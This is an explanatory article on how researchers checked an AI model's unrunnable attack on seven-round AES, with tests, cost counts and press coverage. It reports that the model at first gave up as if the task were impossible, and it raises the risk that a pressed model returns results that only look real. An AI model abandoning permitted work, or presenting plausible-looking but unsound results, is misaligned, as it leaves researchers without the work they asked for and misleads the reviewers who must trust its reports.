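# Verifying AI-generated research claims when full confirmation is too expensive

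## Why some research results cannot be checked by repeating them

Scientists ordinarily check a result by repeating the work, but some results would cost more to repeat than anyone could pay. AI systems have begun to produce such results, though the problem of judging them is older than AI. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, have for decades published attacks that no computer could carry out, and they have had to find other grounds for believing or rejecting them.

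Two results from AI models in 2026 differ greatly in this respect. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to factor a 270-digit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two prime factors, each 135 digits long. The number is one of a series of public challenges for RSA, a widely used encryption method whose public keys contain the product of two secret primes. Scientific American explained that month that anyone who can recover the primes can read the encrypted messages. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which is equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics processors running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) lists it as the second record in 16 days.

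Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which a computer does in far less than a second and a person could do on paper with about 18,000 single-digit products. The checker doesn't need to trust Weis or know how the software found the factors. Finding the factors is hard, at least by published methods. That qualification has mattered since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems or the methods.

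The other result is an attack that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found on a weakened, seven-round form of AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini estimate that the attack takes a little over 2^89 encryptions by their most favourable count, and write that they had "no hope of verifying it by actually running it end-to-end". This result can't be checked by multiplication, because it describes a procedure and claims both that the procedure would find the secret key and that it would take about that much work.

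### Ciphers, rounds and attackers

A cipher uses a secret key, which is a string of bits, to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). The version of AES that Mythos attacked has a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128 possible keys. It encrypts 16 bytes of the message at a time by applying the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, moves and mixes the bytes, and then combines the result with part of the key. A single round hides little, and the cipher's strength comes from repeating it. Researchers therefore study reduced-round ciphers, which use fewer rounds than the real cipher.

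Analysts typically assume that the attacker knows everything about the cipher except the key, a convention that *Computer Security/Lecture Notes*, from Rutgers University, traces to Kerckhoffs's principle. They then specify what else the attacker can see. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, gets the owner of the key to encrypt them, and studies the resulting ciphertexts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as the most common assumption in work on ciphers like AES. Analysts deliberately give the attacker this much access because a cipher that withstands such an attack will also withstand an attacker who can only eavesdrop.

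Cryptographers write the amount of computation as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the amount, and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand. So 2^89 is smaller than 2^128 by a factor of about 550 billion, even though 89 is about two thirds of 128.

An attack requires data (encrypted messages), time (computing work) and memory (storage). The seven-round attack requires about 2^105 chosen messages of 16 bytes each, the work of about 2^89 encryptions, and storage for about 2^90 blocks of 16 bytes.

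Suppose one machine performs a billion AES encryptions a second and the attacker owns a million such machines. Then 2^89 encryptions would take about 20,000 years, or 200 years on a fleet a hundred times faster. Delivering the data would take much longer. The messages come to 2^109 bytes, and a link carrying a terabyte a second would need about 20 trillion years to deliver them. Buying more computers would not shorten this, because the owner of the key has to encrypt every message. Storing the table would take around a quadrillion 20-terabyte disks.

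The factoring records give another yardstick. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a cipher with a 74-bit key. A number of that size was factored 16 days before RSA-896 was, and the computation was reported as a record. If the estimate is right, 2^89 is about 33,000 times as much work. The comparison is rough because it uses a formula to convert one kind of work into another.

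### Why cryptographers publish attacks that nobody can run

An attack on AES that takes 20,000 years on a million machines poses no practical threat to people who use AES. Cryptographers still publish such attacks because they compare them with brute force, which means trying every key. Schneier's 2000 teaching paper, *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, counts any weakness that an attacker could exploit with less work than brute force as a break. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break, even if it requires impractical amounts of chosen plaintext or storage, or works only on a reduced-round version of the cipher.

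The bar is this low because attacks improve. Schneier observed that most breaks start on reduced-round variants and that someone extends them to the full cipher later, perhaps years later. Designers can therefore use an attack on seven rounds out of ten to judge how much margin they have left. Failed attacks are useful too. Anthropic and OpenAI write that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and a record of failed or weak attacks is most of the evidence anyone has when judging a cipher.

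Attacks that nobody can carry out also change real products. SHA-3 is a standard hash function, a procedure that condenses any file into a short fingerprint, and like a cipher it works in rounds. Its designers submitted it with 18 rounds and raised the number to 24 after an attack on the 18-round version appeared that would take 2^1024 steps. In *6 years after too much crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson notes that the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. He considers the extra rounds wasteful, since as of November 2025 nobody had a practical attack on more than five rounds. He may well be right, but computers all over the world now go through a third more rounds each time they use SHA-3 because of an attack that nobody will ever run. A mistaken claim of an attack could have had the same effect, so it matters whether such claims are true.

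### Evidence that stands in for a full run

Schneier warned his students that some cryptanalysis papers contain mistakes. He advised them to implement attacks rather than only read about them, because an implementation often exposes subtleties that theoretical analysis misses. The strongest form of that advice is a full run, which carries out the claimed procedure from start to finish at its real size. When a full run isn't feasible, researchers combine weaker pieces of evidence.

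| Kind of evidence | What the checker does | What a good outcome can show |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down test | Runs the whole method on a smaller version of the problem, such as a cipher with a 24-bit key | The parts of the method work together |
| Component test | Runs one part of the method at real size, without the rest | That part behaves as the argument requires |
| Planted-key test | Sets the secret key, then uses that knowledge to skip the steps nobody can afford | The method recognises the right key at real size |
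| Cost model | Counts the work by fixed rules, for example in table lookups or logic gates | The attack is cheaper than earlier ones under the same rules |
| Proof | Derives a statement about the method from its definitions | The statement holds in every case, including those nobody could test |
| Expert reading | Studies the argument with knowledge of the field | The claim survives the objections specialists know to raise, and they can say what it implies |

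A full run, where possible, settles most of what these pieces leave open. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers can pick a random key, run the program and check whether it recovers the key. Anthropic said this made them much more confident in the LEA attack than in the one on AES. The same model produced both attacks, and the difference in confidence comes entirely from which one the researchers could run in full.

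Each substitute can miss some errors, often different ones from the others. A scaled-down test might use a cipher with a 24-bit key, which has fewer than 17 million possible keys. If a flaw made the attack accept one wrong key in a billion, a test at that size would very probably not reveal it, but an attack on real AES, which makes vastly more guesses, would run into it constantly. A component test at real size might catch the flaw, but it would not show whether the parts work together. Cost models usually rely on at least one heuristic (unproved) assumption, such as that wrong keys give random-looking output. If that assumption fails, the total can be badly off even when all the arithmetic is correct.

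Proofs require no sampling. Some researchers write the proof in a formal language so that a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check every step. A person still has to check that the proved statement is the one the attack depends on, which can be harder than it sounds.

Expert reading is the least mechanical item in the table, but reviewers may have to rely on it heavily for attacks that require enormous amounts of computation. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared a set of results about lattice cryptography, a leading family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on some of these systems. Two weeks later, the group published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Its members judged that the attack would need far more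 than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions in the current US standards, making it much less efficient there than known attacks. They thought the attack was important because of how the number of operations grows as the systems get larger in one particular respect, and they expected improvements soon. No test run could have supplied this information, but it concerns what the claim means more than whether the mathematics is right, and the group did not report checking the argument line by line.

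### Completeness and soundness

A checking procedure is complete if it accepts right answers, and sound if it rejects wrong ones or accepts them too rarely to matter. A ticket gate at a concert, for example, is complete if it admits everyone with a valid ticket and sound if it keeps out people with forged ones. Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate that always stays open is complete and one that never opens is sound.

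How rarely the gate must let a forgery through depends on how many forgers try. If one forgery in a thousand gets through and ten people try, the organisers have little to worry about. If a million try, about a thousand get in. An attack on a cipher is like the gate with a million forgers, because it tests a huge number of wrong guesses to find the single right one.

Multiplying the two claimed factors of RSA-896 and comparing the product with the challenge number is a test that is both complete and sound. The right factors always give the challenge number, and no wrong pair does. A weaker test compares only the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391. The true factors always pass this test, so it is complete, but it is not sound, because any other two numbers with the same endings also pass.

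For an attack that nobody can run, completeness is usually easier to test than soundness. The examiner plants a key, arranges for the right answer to come up, and checks whether the method accepts it. Fifty trials with fifty keys give strong evidence. Soundness depends on how the method handles all the wrong answers, and there are too many to try, so the evidence has to come from samples, statistical measurements or proof.

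### Why AI-written research makes the question urgent

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help a judge accept or reject claims the judge could not fully check alone. The judge may be a person or an AI model, and has less skill or time than the claim's author. In one proposed method, called debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before the judge. Much of the worry behind this research concerns future systems whose work is beyond human understanding. The AES attack is a present-day case, but a mild one, because the people checking it could still learn what they needed.

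Mythos took a week to find the attack, and the model usage cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic estimated that its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the claim and preparing the paper. They were not specialists in the field, who would presumably have been quicker. Still, checking the result took more time and skilled attention than producing it. It did not necessarily cost more, since a month of two people's work may not come to more than $100,000. But the supply of experts may matter more than the dollar cost. A laboratory with more money can run more copies of a model next week, but it cannot as quickly find more people who understand meet-in-the-middle attacks on AES, the kind Mythos found.

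Reviewers can also infer less from authorship when a model produces the result. A person who devises an attack has normally understood it before anyone else sees it, and reviewers assume as much. Nasr and Carlini started from an argument that neither of them had thought of, and they call it uncomfortable that people now mainly verify what a model has produced. Anthropic expects this strain to spread as human researchers become the bottleneck in deciding whether results are valid, new and useful.

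Cryptographers have started using AI to help check results too. The members of CIRG used AI models to help optimise the lattice attack and estimate the resources it would need, so part of the expert review now relies on AI output that someone also has to judge.

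## Seven-round AES: what was claimed and how its cost was counted

Anthropic's researchers had some trouble getting Claude Mythos Preview to attack AES at all. One of them had built a scaffold, a program that lets a model test ideas by experiment and pass notes to later runs. The early runs produced nothing. The model's explanation was that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". This was reasonable, because the attack it eventually improved on had been unbeaten since 2013.

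Anthropic published the researcher's prompts verbatim, and none of them contained any cryptography. The prompt that got the model started said that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and that they need a good amount of prompting. Mythos responded by rewriting its own scaffold with instructions to look for new ideas, and some of what it then found helped against six rounds. The researcher asked why it wasn't attacking seven, and sent three more substantive messages while it worked. In these, the researcher told it to stop looking for simple attacks, refused to let it switch to another cipher, and repeated that easy results were not enough.

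After about three days and several hundred million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), one run produced the central idea, which the model named the Möbius Bridge. Refining it took a few more days, and by the end the model had written about a billion tokens at a cost of roughly $100,000.

Nasr and Carlini call the discovery completely autonomous. That seems fair for the mathematics, but people chose the cipher and the number of rounds and kept rejecting easier targets, as the plain-language walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* also notes. Anthropic released the chain of thought from the run that found the idea, but outsiders can't fully check it because Mythos itself rewrote the text for clarity and summarised the programs it had run and their output.

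The persistent prompting that got Mythos past a mistaken refusal is also a reason to examine its answer closely. The researcher asked for something publishable and would not accept a report that there was nothing to find. A model under such instructions could easily return something that only looks like an attack. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, warned the day after the announcement that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones.

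### The 2013 attack and the byte it had to guess

Mythos started from a meet-in-the-middle attack that Derbez, Fouque and Jean described in their 2013 paper *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. In this kind of attack, the attacker works inwards from both ends of the cipher and looks for a match in the middle.

Before seeing any messages, the attacker builds a table of the sequences that the four middle rounds can produce from a set of 256 related inputs, taking one output byte for each input. In principle there are 2^2048 such sequences, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that 25 bytes of the cipher's internal state determine the whole sequence, so the table needs at most 2^200 entries. That is still far more than the number of 128-bit keys. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir cut the table to 2^127 entries in 2010, and Derbez and colleagues cut it to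 2^80. Derbez and colleagues also gave a version with 2^88 entries that needs fewer messages, and Mythos improved that version.

After receiving the encrypted messages, the attacker guesses some key bytes from the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and looks up the result in the table. The 2^105 messages yield about 2^72 promising pairs, of which on average one behaves as the attack needs. Sometimes none does, so the attack succeeds about 63% of the time. For each pair, the attacker must consider nine key bytes. Constraints leave only 256 combinations for the four bytes at the top of the cipher and another 256 for the four at the bottom. The ninth byte is unconstrained, so the attacker tries all 256 values and does a separate lookup for each.

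Mythos found a way to skip those 256 trials. It computes a fingerprint of the data that is the same whatever the ninth byte is, and compares that with fingerprints stored in the table. A later step recovers the byte. This works because AES replaces bytes using a table that comes from a short algebraic formula, and the fingerprint can cancel the formula's effect on the data. The new idea extends a known pattern, since Dunkelman and his co-authors had removed a different byte in 2010 with a simpler fingerprint that ignores the order of the values.

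Other researchers were evidently close to it. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to reduce both the time and the memory of the same 2013 attack. It reached a preprint archive on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, which left very little time to write it in response. The result makes it more plausible that the 2013 attack could be improved at this point, but it doesn't confirm Nasr and Carlini's costs, because the method differs.

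### From key guesses to encryptions

The old attack's 2^72 pairs and 2^24 key guesses per pair give 2^96 iterations. In each iteration, the attacker partly decrypts 256 messages with five table lookups per message, or 1,280 lookups in all. A full AES encryption uses 160 lookups, sixteen in each of ten rounds. Each iteration therefore takes as much work as eight encryptions, and the total is 2^99 encryptions.

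Removing the ninth byte leaves 2^88 iterations. If each still took 1,280 lookups, the new attack would take 2^91 encryptions and be exactly 256 times faster than the 2013 attack. But computing the fingerprint in the most direct way takes about half a million lookups per iteration, which brings the total to 2^99.7 encryptions, slightly worse than in 2013. By this count, the bridge alone saves nothing, and the gain depends on computing the fingerprint with fewer lookups.

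Mythos found several ways to do that. Rearranging the formula reduces the work to 1,690 lookups per iteration, for a total of 2^91.4 encryptions. Taking the guesses in an order where neighbouring ones share most of their work reduces the lookups to 973, and storing some intermediate results reduces them to 540. A second kind of fingerprint, which takes less work to finish, reduces them to 395 and the total to 2^89.3. The total is about 194 times smaller than 2^99 at 1,690 lookups and about 830 times smaller at 395, which gives the announced "200-800×".

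Nasr and Carlini tell readers who distrust "the finer bookkeeping" to use 2^91.4. The later savings replace lookups with operations that a processor has to carry out but this model doesn't count, such as combining long strings of bits. Nasr and Carlini also say that there is no standard way to count this extra work. They took the figure of 160 lookups per encryption from the 2013 paper, where Derbez and colleagues count five lookups as one thirty-second of an encryption. Using the same rate makes the two totals comparable, though neither may be close to the work a computer would have to do.

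The total of 2^89.3 also leaves out building the table, since it covers only the work done after the messages arrive. By Nasr and Carlini's figures, including the table would add about two thirds, bringing the total to about 2^90 and reducing the largest claimed gain from a factor of about 830 to about 500. The old attack's total would hardly change, because its guessing takes far more work than building its table.

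### Timing the two attacks on a processor

Nasr and Carlini also wrote programs for both attacks and timed them on the same machine. Neither attack can run in full, so they measured the processor cycles needed to make one table entry and to test one guess, then multiplied by the number of entries and guesses. These totals include building the table.

| Measure | 2013 attack | New attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
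| Iterations | 2^96 | 2^88 | 256 |
| Lookups, simpler count | 2^99 encryptions | 2^91.4 encryptions | about 194 |
| Lookups, all optimisations | 2^99 encryptions | 2^89.3 encryptions | about 830 |
| Timed, old attack as published | 2^106.5 cycles | 2^98 cycles | 2^8.50, about 360 |
| Timed, old attack with the same optimisations | 2^104.84 cycles | 2^98 cycles | 2^6.84, about 115 |
| Largest of data, time and memory | 2^105 | 2^105 | none |
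| Largest of the three, rebalanced versions | 2^99 | 2^96.3 | about 6.5 |

The new attack takes 376 cycles per table entry and 649 per candidate. The 2013 attack takes 371,236 cycles per candidate as published, because that includes the loop over 256 values, and 117,141 with the same programming improvements as the new attack. The gain over the published version is 360, which lies inside the announced range and is the relevant figure for an attacker choosing between the two published methods. The gain over the improved version is 115, well below the range. This is a better estimate of the fingerprint's own contribution, since some of the other savings would have helped the 2013 attack too.

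Both figures are rough. The program that Nasr and Carlini timed lacked one of the optimisations they counted, so it made 1,538 lookups per candidate instead of 388, and a complete version might be faster. They also ran the two programs alternately, to cancel out changes in the processor's speed, and found that an old candidate with the improvements took 277 times as long as a new one, whereas the cycle counts above give a ratio of 180. Using 277 would raise the gain from 115 to about 175. The timing calculation also seems to contain a slip, because it gives the old attack 2^80 table entries, while the paper elsewhere gives 2^88 for the same amount of data. Correcting this would raise the old attack's published total by only about 3%, but a reader can find the slip without running anything.

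A scaled-down test provides another reason not to equate lookups with time. On a small cipher with a 24-bit key, where both attacks can finish, the new attack made 64 times fewer table lookups per key but was only about 18 times faster (38 seconds against 680), because each fingerprint takes longer to compute.

Timing also changes the absolute amount of work, depending on how the encryption is done. An ordinary software encryption took 196 cycles on the test machine, so the new attack's 2^98 cycles are equivalent to 2^90.4 encryptions, close to the count. But with the special AES instructions in modern processors, an encryption takes only 5.63 cycles, which makes the attack equivalent to 2^95.5 encryptions. The attacker with a million machines would then need about 1.8 million years instead of 20,000.

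### The messages still cost the most

An attacker needs all three of data, time and memory, so cryptographers often compare attacks by whichever is largest. In the 2013 attack, the largest is data, at 2^105 chosen messages, and Mythos did not reduce it. Nasr and Carlini write that data remains the bottleneck, so the overall complexity "has not improved".

Neither the old time total nor the new one includes the work of processing the encrypted messages. To find the promising pairs, the attacker has to sort through all 2^105 of them. Even at one lookup per message, that is as much work as 2^97.7 encryptions, more than 300 times the headline count of 2^89.3. If both totals included this work, the new attack would be at most about 3.5 times as fast as the old one. Derbez and colleagues counted the messages as part of the time in a simpler version of their attack, which needs 2^113 of them, but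 left them out of the 2^99. Nasr and Carlini also left them out so that their figure would be comparable.

Both attacks can trade data for memory. The attacker builds many tables, each suited to a different pattern in the messages, so that one of the patterns turns up after fewer messages. With 2^8 tables, the 2013 attack needs 2^97 messages, 2^99 time and 2^98 memory. Nasr and Carlini use 480 tables and a shorter fingerprint, and need 2^96.1 messages, 2^96.3 time and 2^96.1 memory. This reduces the largest of the three figures by a factor of about 6.5. They also calculated the largest figure for the same 480 tables with the old kind of entry and got 2^99.2, so the gain comes from the fingerprint and not from the new arrangement of tables.

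The rebalanced version relies on the heuristic assumption that wrong candidates match a stored fingerprint by chance only about once in 2^96 tries. Experiments could confirm the expected pattern only down to a rate of once in 2^62 tries. A longer fingerprint makes the assumption unnecessary but raises the attack's complexity to 2^96.9, so the gain is a factor of a little over four.

The choice of baseline also matters here, but this time the usual one understates the new attack's improvement. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026) lists the time of the rebalanced 2013 attack as 2^99 + 2^100. The larger term matches the cost of building the attack's tables, which the usual figure of 2^99 omits. Nasr and Carlini's 2^96.3 includes table building, so the improvement would be about 20 times if both figures included it. Sun and colleagues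 presented their list in late August 2026 without the Mythos result, perhaps because they had prepared the list earlier.

### Which figures reached readers

Nasr and Carlini's paper contains everything needed to qualify the headline, but some of it comes late. In the abstract, they give the range from 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 and add that the data requirement is the same. They admit in the detailed section on costs, just before the rebalanced version, that the overall complexity has not improved. They report the timed gains at the end of the verification section and in the last appendix.

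Anthropic's announcement led with the counted gain of 200 to 800 times. It said that the figure depends on how one measures the running time, that the attack needs 2^105 messages, and that it is "completely impractical". Its main text did not include the timed gains or say that the largest resource requirement was unchanged. The headline figure follows the counting rules that specialists in this field use, so it isn't false, but it is a flattering choice from the figures the researchers had. Most readers would take "200-800×" to mean that somebody had timed the attack.

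Press reports mostly repeated the claimed 200- to 800-fold speedup. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, gave the same range under a headline about flaws that "years of expert review missed". For AES, "flaw" is a strong word, since the designers published the formula behind the byte table and chose it because it resists another kind of attack. The Hacker News (2026) was more careful and explained that Anthropic had projected the full cost from measurements of components. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) summarised that report and kept the speedup but left out how the cost was projected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a link post that the work as a whole took 60 hours, but Anthropic gave that figure for its separate attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme.

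Cryptographers were less enthusiastic. Green called the result a modest constant-factor improvement and doubted how "real" the speedup was, since an on-paper analysis might not hold up once somebody worked out all the details. The timings remove part of this doubt by showing that the central step runs much faster on a processor. The doubt remains for the attack as a whole, because its message sorting and use of an enormous table have been analyzed only on paper. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* was unusual in that it listed the old and new times alongside the unchanged data requirement and identified data as the dominant requirement.

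Jon Callas, a cryptographer writing on a mailing list (Callas (2026), *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*), accepted the result as real but thought it "not a big deal" because of the data. He also said it would not be publishable if a human had done it. That looks too harsh, since four academics submitted an improvement to the same attack that week. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, found the original result noteworthy by any standard because new results on AES are rare.

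Aumasson also suggested that the more significant finding may be that Mythos found no stronger attack. That is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. Mythos spent about a week on the problem, and its earliest runs stopped on the assumption that there was nothing easy to find.

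## Seven-round AES: what the tests showed and what they could not show

The complexity estimates for the seven-round attack assume that it works. The attack could fail by missing the right guess when that guess comes up (a failure of completeness), or by accepting so many wrong guesses that weeding them out takes more work than the attack saves (a failure of soundness).

Soundness is much harder to test. The attack makes 2^88 guesses and looks each one up in a table of 2^88 entries. That amounts to about 2^176 comparisons, nearly all between a guess and an entry that should not match. Nasr and Carlini's largest reported test made about 2^70 comparisons.

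### Why a right guess should match

Much of the evidence for completeness is a derivation. AES treats each byte as a member of a field of 256 elements, a number system in which addition is XOR (written ⊕) and every byte except zero has an inverse. Its byte table inverts a byte and then applies a fixed linear step and a constant. Each entry in the attacker's table stands for 255 differences d between values inside the cipher. When the guess is right, the attacker can compute 255 corresponding values g from the encrypted messages, and Nasr and Carlini show that

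g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

where s is a single unknown byte shared by all 255. In other words, if the attacker inverts the differences, multiplies them all by one constant and adds another, the result is the collection computed from the messages.

The fingerprint does not depend on the two constants. In the final version of the attack, the program records which of the 256 possible byte values occur an odd number of times, as a string of 256 bits. It then rearranges the bits into a standard order that cancels both constants, and keeps the first 13 bytes. A correct guess and its table entry should therefore give the same 13 bytes, whatever s is.

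Zero has no inverse, so AES defines its inverse as zero, which breaks the formula for about two of the 256 values on average. The errors cancel when an even number of values break, but about half the time the number is odd and the fingerprints disagree. Both sides therefore compute a second fingerprint with an extra zero added to the collection, which matches in the odd cases. If s is zero, which happens one time in 256, neither fingerprint matches and the attack misses the pair. Nasr and Carlini allow for this with about 0.4% more messages.

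The preprint by Bao and colleagues supports this part of the argument. They use the cross-ratio, a classical quantity computed from four values, to follow related messages through the inversion step without knowing the key. The rebalanced version of Mythos's attack stores ratios of the form (D3 ⊕ D1)/(D2 ⊕ D1), where each D is an inverted difference, and a line of algebra shows that these are also cross-ratios. Two groups therefore found a use for the cross-ratio in the same 2013 attack at about the same time. This is good evidence that the idea is sound, but the algebra was the step that needed support least, because Nasr and Carlini were already "extremely confident" in it and a specialist can check it on paper.

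### Fifty planted keys

Nasr and Carlini also tested the method on real seven-round AES, using 50 random 128-bit keys that they knew in advance. Knowing each key let them skip the attack's two infeasible steps. The real attack needs 2^105 messages to find one pair that behaves in the right way, but they used the key to construct such a pair directly. The real attack also has to fill its table with 2^88 entries, because the attacker doesn't know which one will match. They computed the entry that should match and had the program look for it among about 17 million decoys.

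From then on, the program used only what an attacker would have. For each key, it tried 16,641 guesses, one of which was right, and looked up both fingerprints for each guess. It used the match to work out the byte it had skipped by using the fingerprint, then the remaining twelve bytes of the last round's key, and then the whole key. It confirmed the whole key with a trial encryption. It recovered all 50 keys.

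The paper doesn't calculate the highest failure rate consistent with 50 successes in 50 trials. If the method failed on a fraction f of keys, it would pass all 50 trials with probability (1 − f)^50. That probability is 5% when f is 5.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%.

The case where s is zero is a known failure that this test would probably miss. The chance that none of 50 keys runs into it is (255/256)^50, or about 82%, and none did. It would take 766 keys to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Nasr and Carlini knew about this case only from the algebra.

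Missing 5.8% of the suitable pairs would hardly affect the attack's completeness, though. The attack succeeds only about 63% of the time anyway, because sometimes the messages contain no suitable pair. The misses would lower that rate to about 61%, and an attacker could make up for the difference with slightly more data.

Nasr and Carlini ran a far larger completeness test on the rebalanced version of the attack. They generated 300 million suitable pairs on the real cipher and checked whether the fingerprints agreed. By its formula, one form of the fingerprint should catch 89.251% of the pairs, and it caught 89.249%, which is within the sampling error. More than a million of the pairs must have had s equal to zero. A sample of 300 million would very probably expose any unknown failure that affects more than one pair in a hundred million, but the test covers a different fingerprint from the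 one in the main attack.

The two shortcuts in the planted-key test leave other gaps. Nasr and Carlini argue that finding the pair carries no new risk, because every step up to that point comes from the 2013 attack. This is reasonable, but nobody has run the 2013 attack at full size either. Confidence in those steps comes from thirteen years of reading by specialists, and the test adds nothing to it. Skipping the table is more serious, because any false matches from wrong guesses would appear there.

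### A full run on a small cipher

The scaled-down test included the skipped steps. Nasr and Carlini used a published miniature of AES with the same seven rounds but a key of only 24 bits. It arranges its data as a two-by-two square of 6-bit cells, while AES uses a four-by-four square of bytes. The attack's table has 71 billion entries, more than 4,000 for every possible key, so running the attack on this cipher is useful only for checking that the attack's parts work together.

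Building the table took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. The program then recovered all eight keys from encrypted messages alone, in 45 to 134 seconds each. It worked through 14 batches of 4,096 messages. Six batches contained no suitable pair, and the program correctly found no key in them. In a later run, it recovered 50 keys out of 50.

This was also the only test in which the attack had to handle false matches. To save space, Nasr and Carlini stored the table as a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that isn't there. Across the eight keys, the program made about 114 million lookups and got about 5.3 million matches, nearly all of them false. It rejected the false ones by solving for the rest of the key and trying it. In a separate run with exact fingerprints and no filter, the fingerprints themselves produced false matches about once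 in 5,700 lookups. That is about 40,000 times as often as with the 2013 fingerprint, which keeps more information about the data. The program rejected all of these false matches.

On real AES, the attack instead rejects false matches by rebuilding the complete table entry behind each match and checking all of its values against the messages. The paper estimates one false match in about 4,000 lookups, so the full attack would have to run this check about 2^76 times. In the planted-key test, the check accepted 50 right answers, but no false match occurred, so the test did not show whether the check rejects wrong ones. There is a strong argument that it would, because a false match would have to agree on about 490 bits to pass. But the test would not have revealed a programming mistake that made the check too lenient.

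The small cipher also leaves out the wide batches that Derbez and colleagues used to reduce the headline attack's data to 2^105 messages. In a wide batch, half of the 16 message bytes vary, compared with a quarter in the simpler version of the attack, which needs 2^113 messages. On a two-by-two square, a wide batch would contain every possible message. Nasr and Carlini tested the small counterpart of the simpler version, so neither of the two end-to-end tests ran the search that reduces the data to 2^105.

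### Counting coincidences among three billion samples

The planted-key test produced no false matches in 1,664,100 lookups, but this provides almost no evidence of soundness. With about 17 million decoys, the lookups amount to 2^44.7 comparisons. If the 13-byte fingerprint behaves as intended, two unrelated collections share one with probability of about 2^-101, so the expected number of false matches was about 2^-56, or roughly 10^-17.

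The planted-key test would probably also have passed a fingerprint that was useless in the real attack. If unrelated collections matched with probability 2^-48, the test would still have shown no false matches about nine times in ten. But the real attack stores two fingerprints for each of the 2^88 entries, so every lookup would have returned about two trillion false matches. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that they "lose soundness" in this test, and they rely on other measurements for soundness.

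The main test is a search for coincidences. Nasr and Carlini generated 3 billion random collections of 255 bytes, computed the fingerprint of each, sorted the results and counted how many pairs agreed on the first byte, the first two bytes and so on. Sorting avoids the need to compare all 4.5 billion billion pairs individually. If each additional byte cuts the number of agreeing pairs by the right factor, it carries the information it should. The result, called the collision entropy, is measured in bits. If a fingerprint has 96 bits of collision entropy, two random collections have the same fingerprint with probability 2^-96.

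Mythos devised two kinds of fingerprint. The first, which has 12 bytes, did very well on this test. About 64 pairs should agree on the first seven bytes by chance, and exactly 64 did. For the second kind, which the final attack uses, measurements of the first six bytes stayed within 0.015 bits of the prediction. From this, Nasr and Carlini estimate that all 13 bytes carry about 101 bits, or 100.6 in the version with an added zero. The attack needs about 97 bits to keep false matches down to one in 256 lookups.

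About half of that total is extrapolation. Agreement on eight or more bytes is too rare to count in a sample of this size, so nobody has measured the last six bytes this way. The test also compares the bytes only in order. Nasr and Carlini conclude that no dependence among "any 7 of the 12 coordinates" is detectable in the first kind, but they counted agreement only on the first seven. They would have missed a relation between, say, the second, ninth and eleventh bytes.

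### The byte that added almost nothing

The same method found a real defect, which Nasr and Carlini describe in an appendix. It affects the first kind of fingerprint in the version with the added zero. In the main text, they report the test only for the version without the zero, which passed, but the attack needs the added zero for about half of the suitable pairs.

| Bytes compared | Bits expected | Bits measured with the added zero |
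|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| 2 | 15.99 | 15.01 |
| 3 | 23.98 | 20.84 |
| 6 | 47.97 | 44.75 |
| 7 | 55.96 | 45.02 |
| 8 | 63.95 | 53.03 |

Each byte should add about 8 bits, but the seventh adds about a quarter of a bit because the first six nearly always determine it. This happens because adding the zero gives the collection an even number of members. Five of the sums behind the fingerprint then share a common factor, so the bytes that depend on them carry some of the same information. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the 12 bytes carry about 85 bits in this version, assuming the last four, which they did not measure, lose nothing more. In the appendix they give the minimum as about 91 bits, a looser figure than the 97 in the main text.

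The missing bits would have removed most of the attack's advantage. With 85 bits, each lookup in the full table would return 8 to 16 false matches, and rejecting each one takes about 2,000 table lookups. The total would be around 2^95 encryptions, making the attack perhaps 10 to 20 times faster than the 2013 one. Nasr and Carlini's simpler count had given a speedup of about 194 times.

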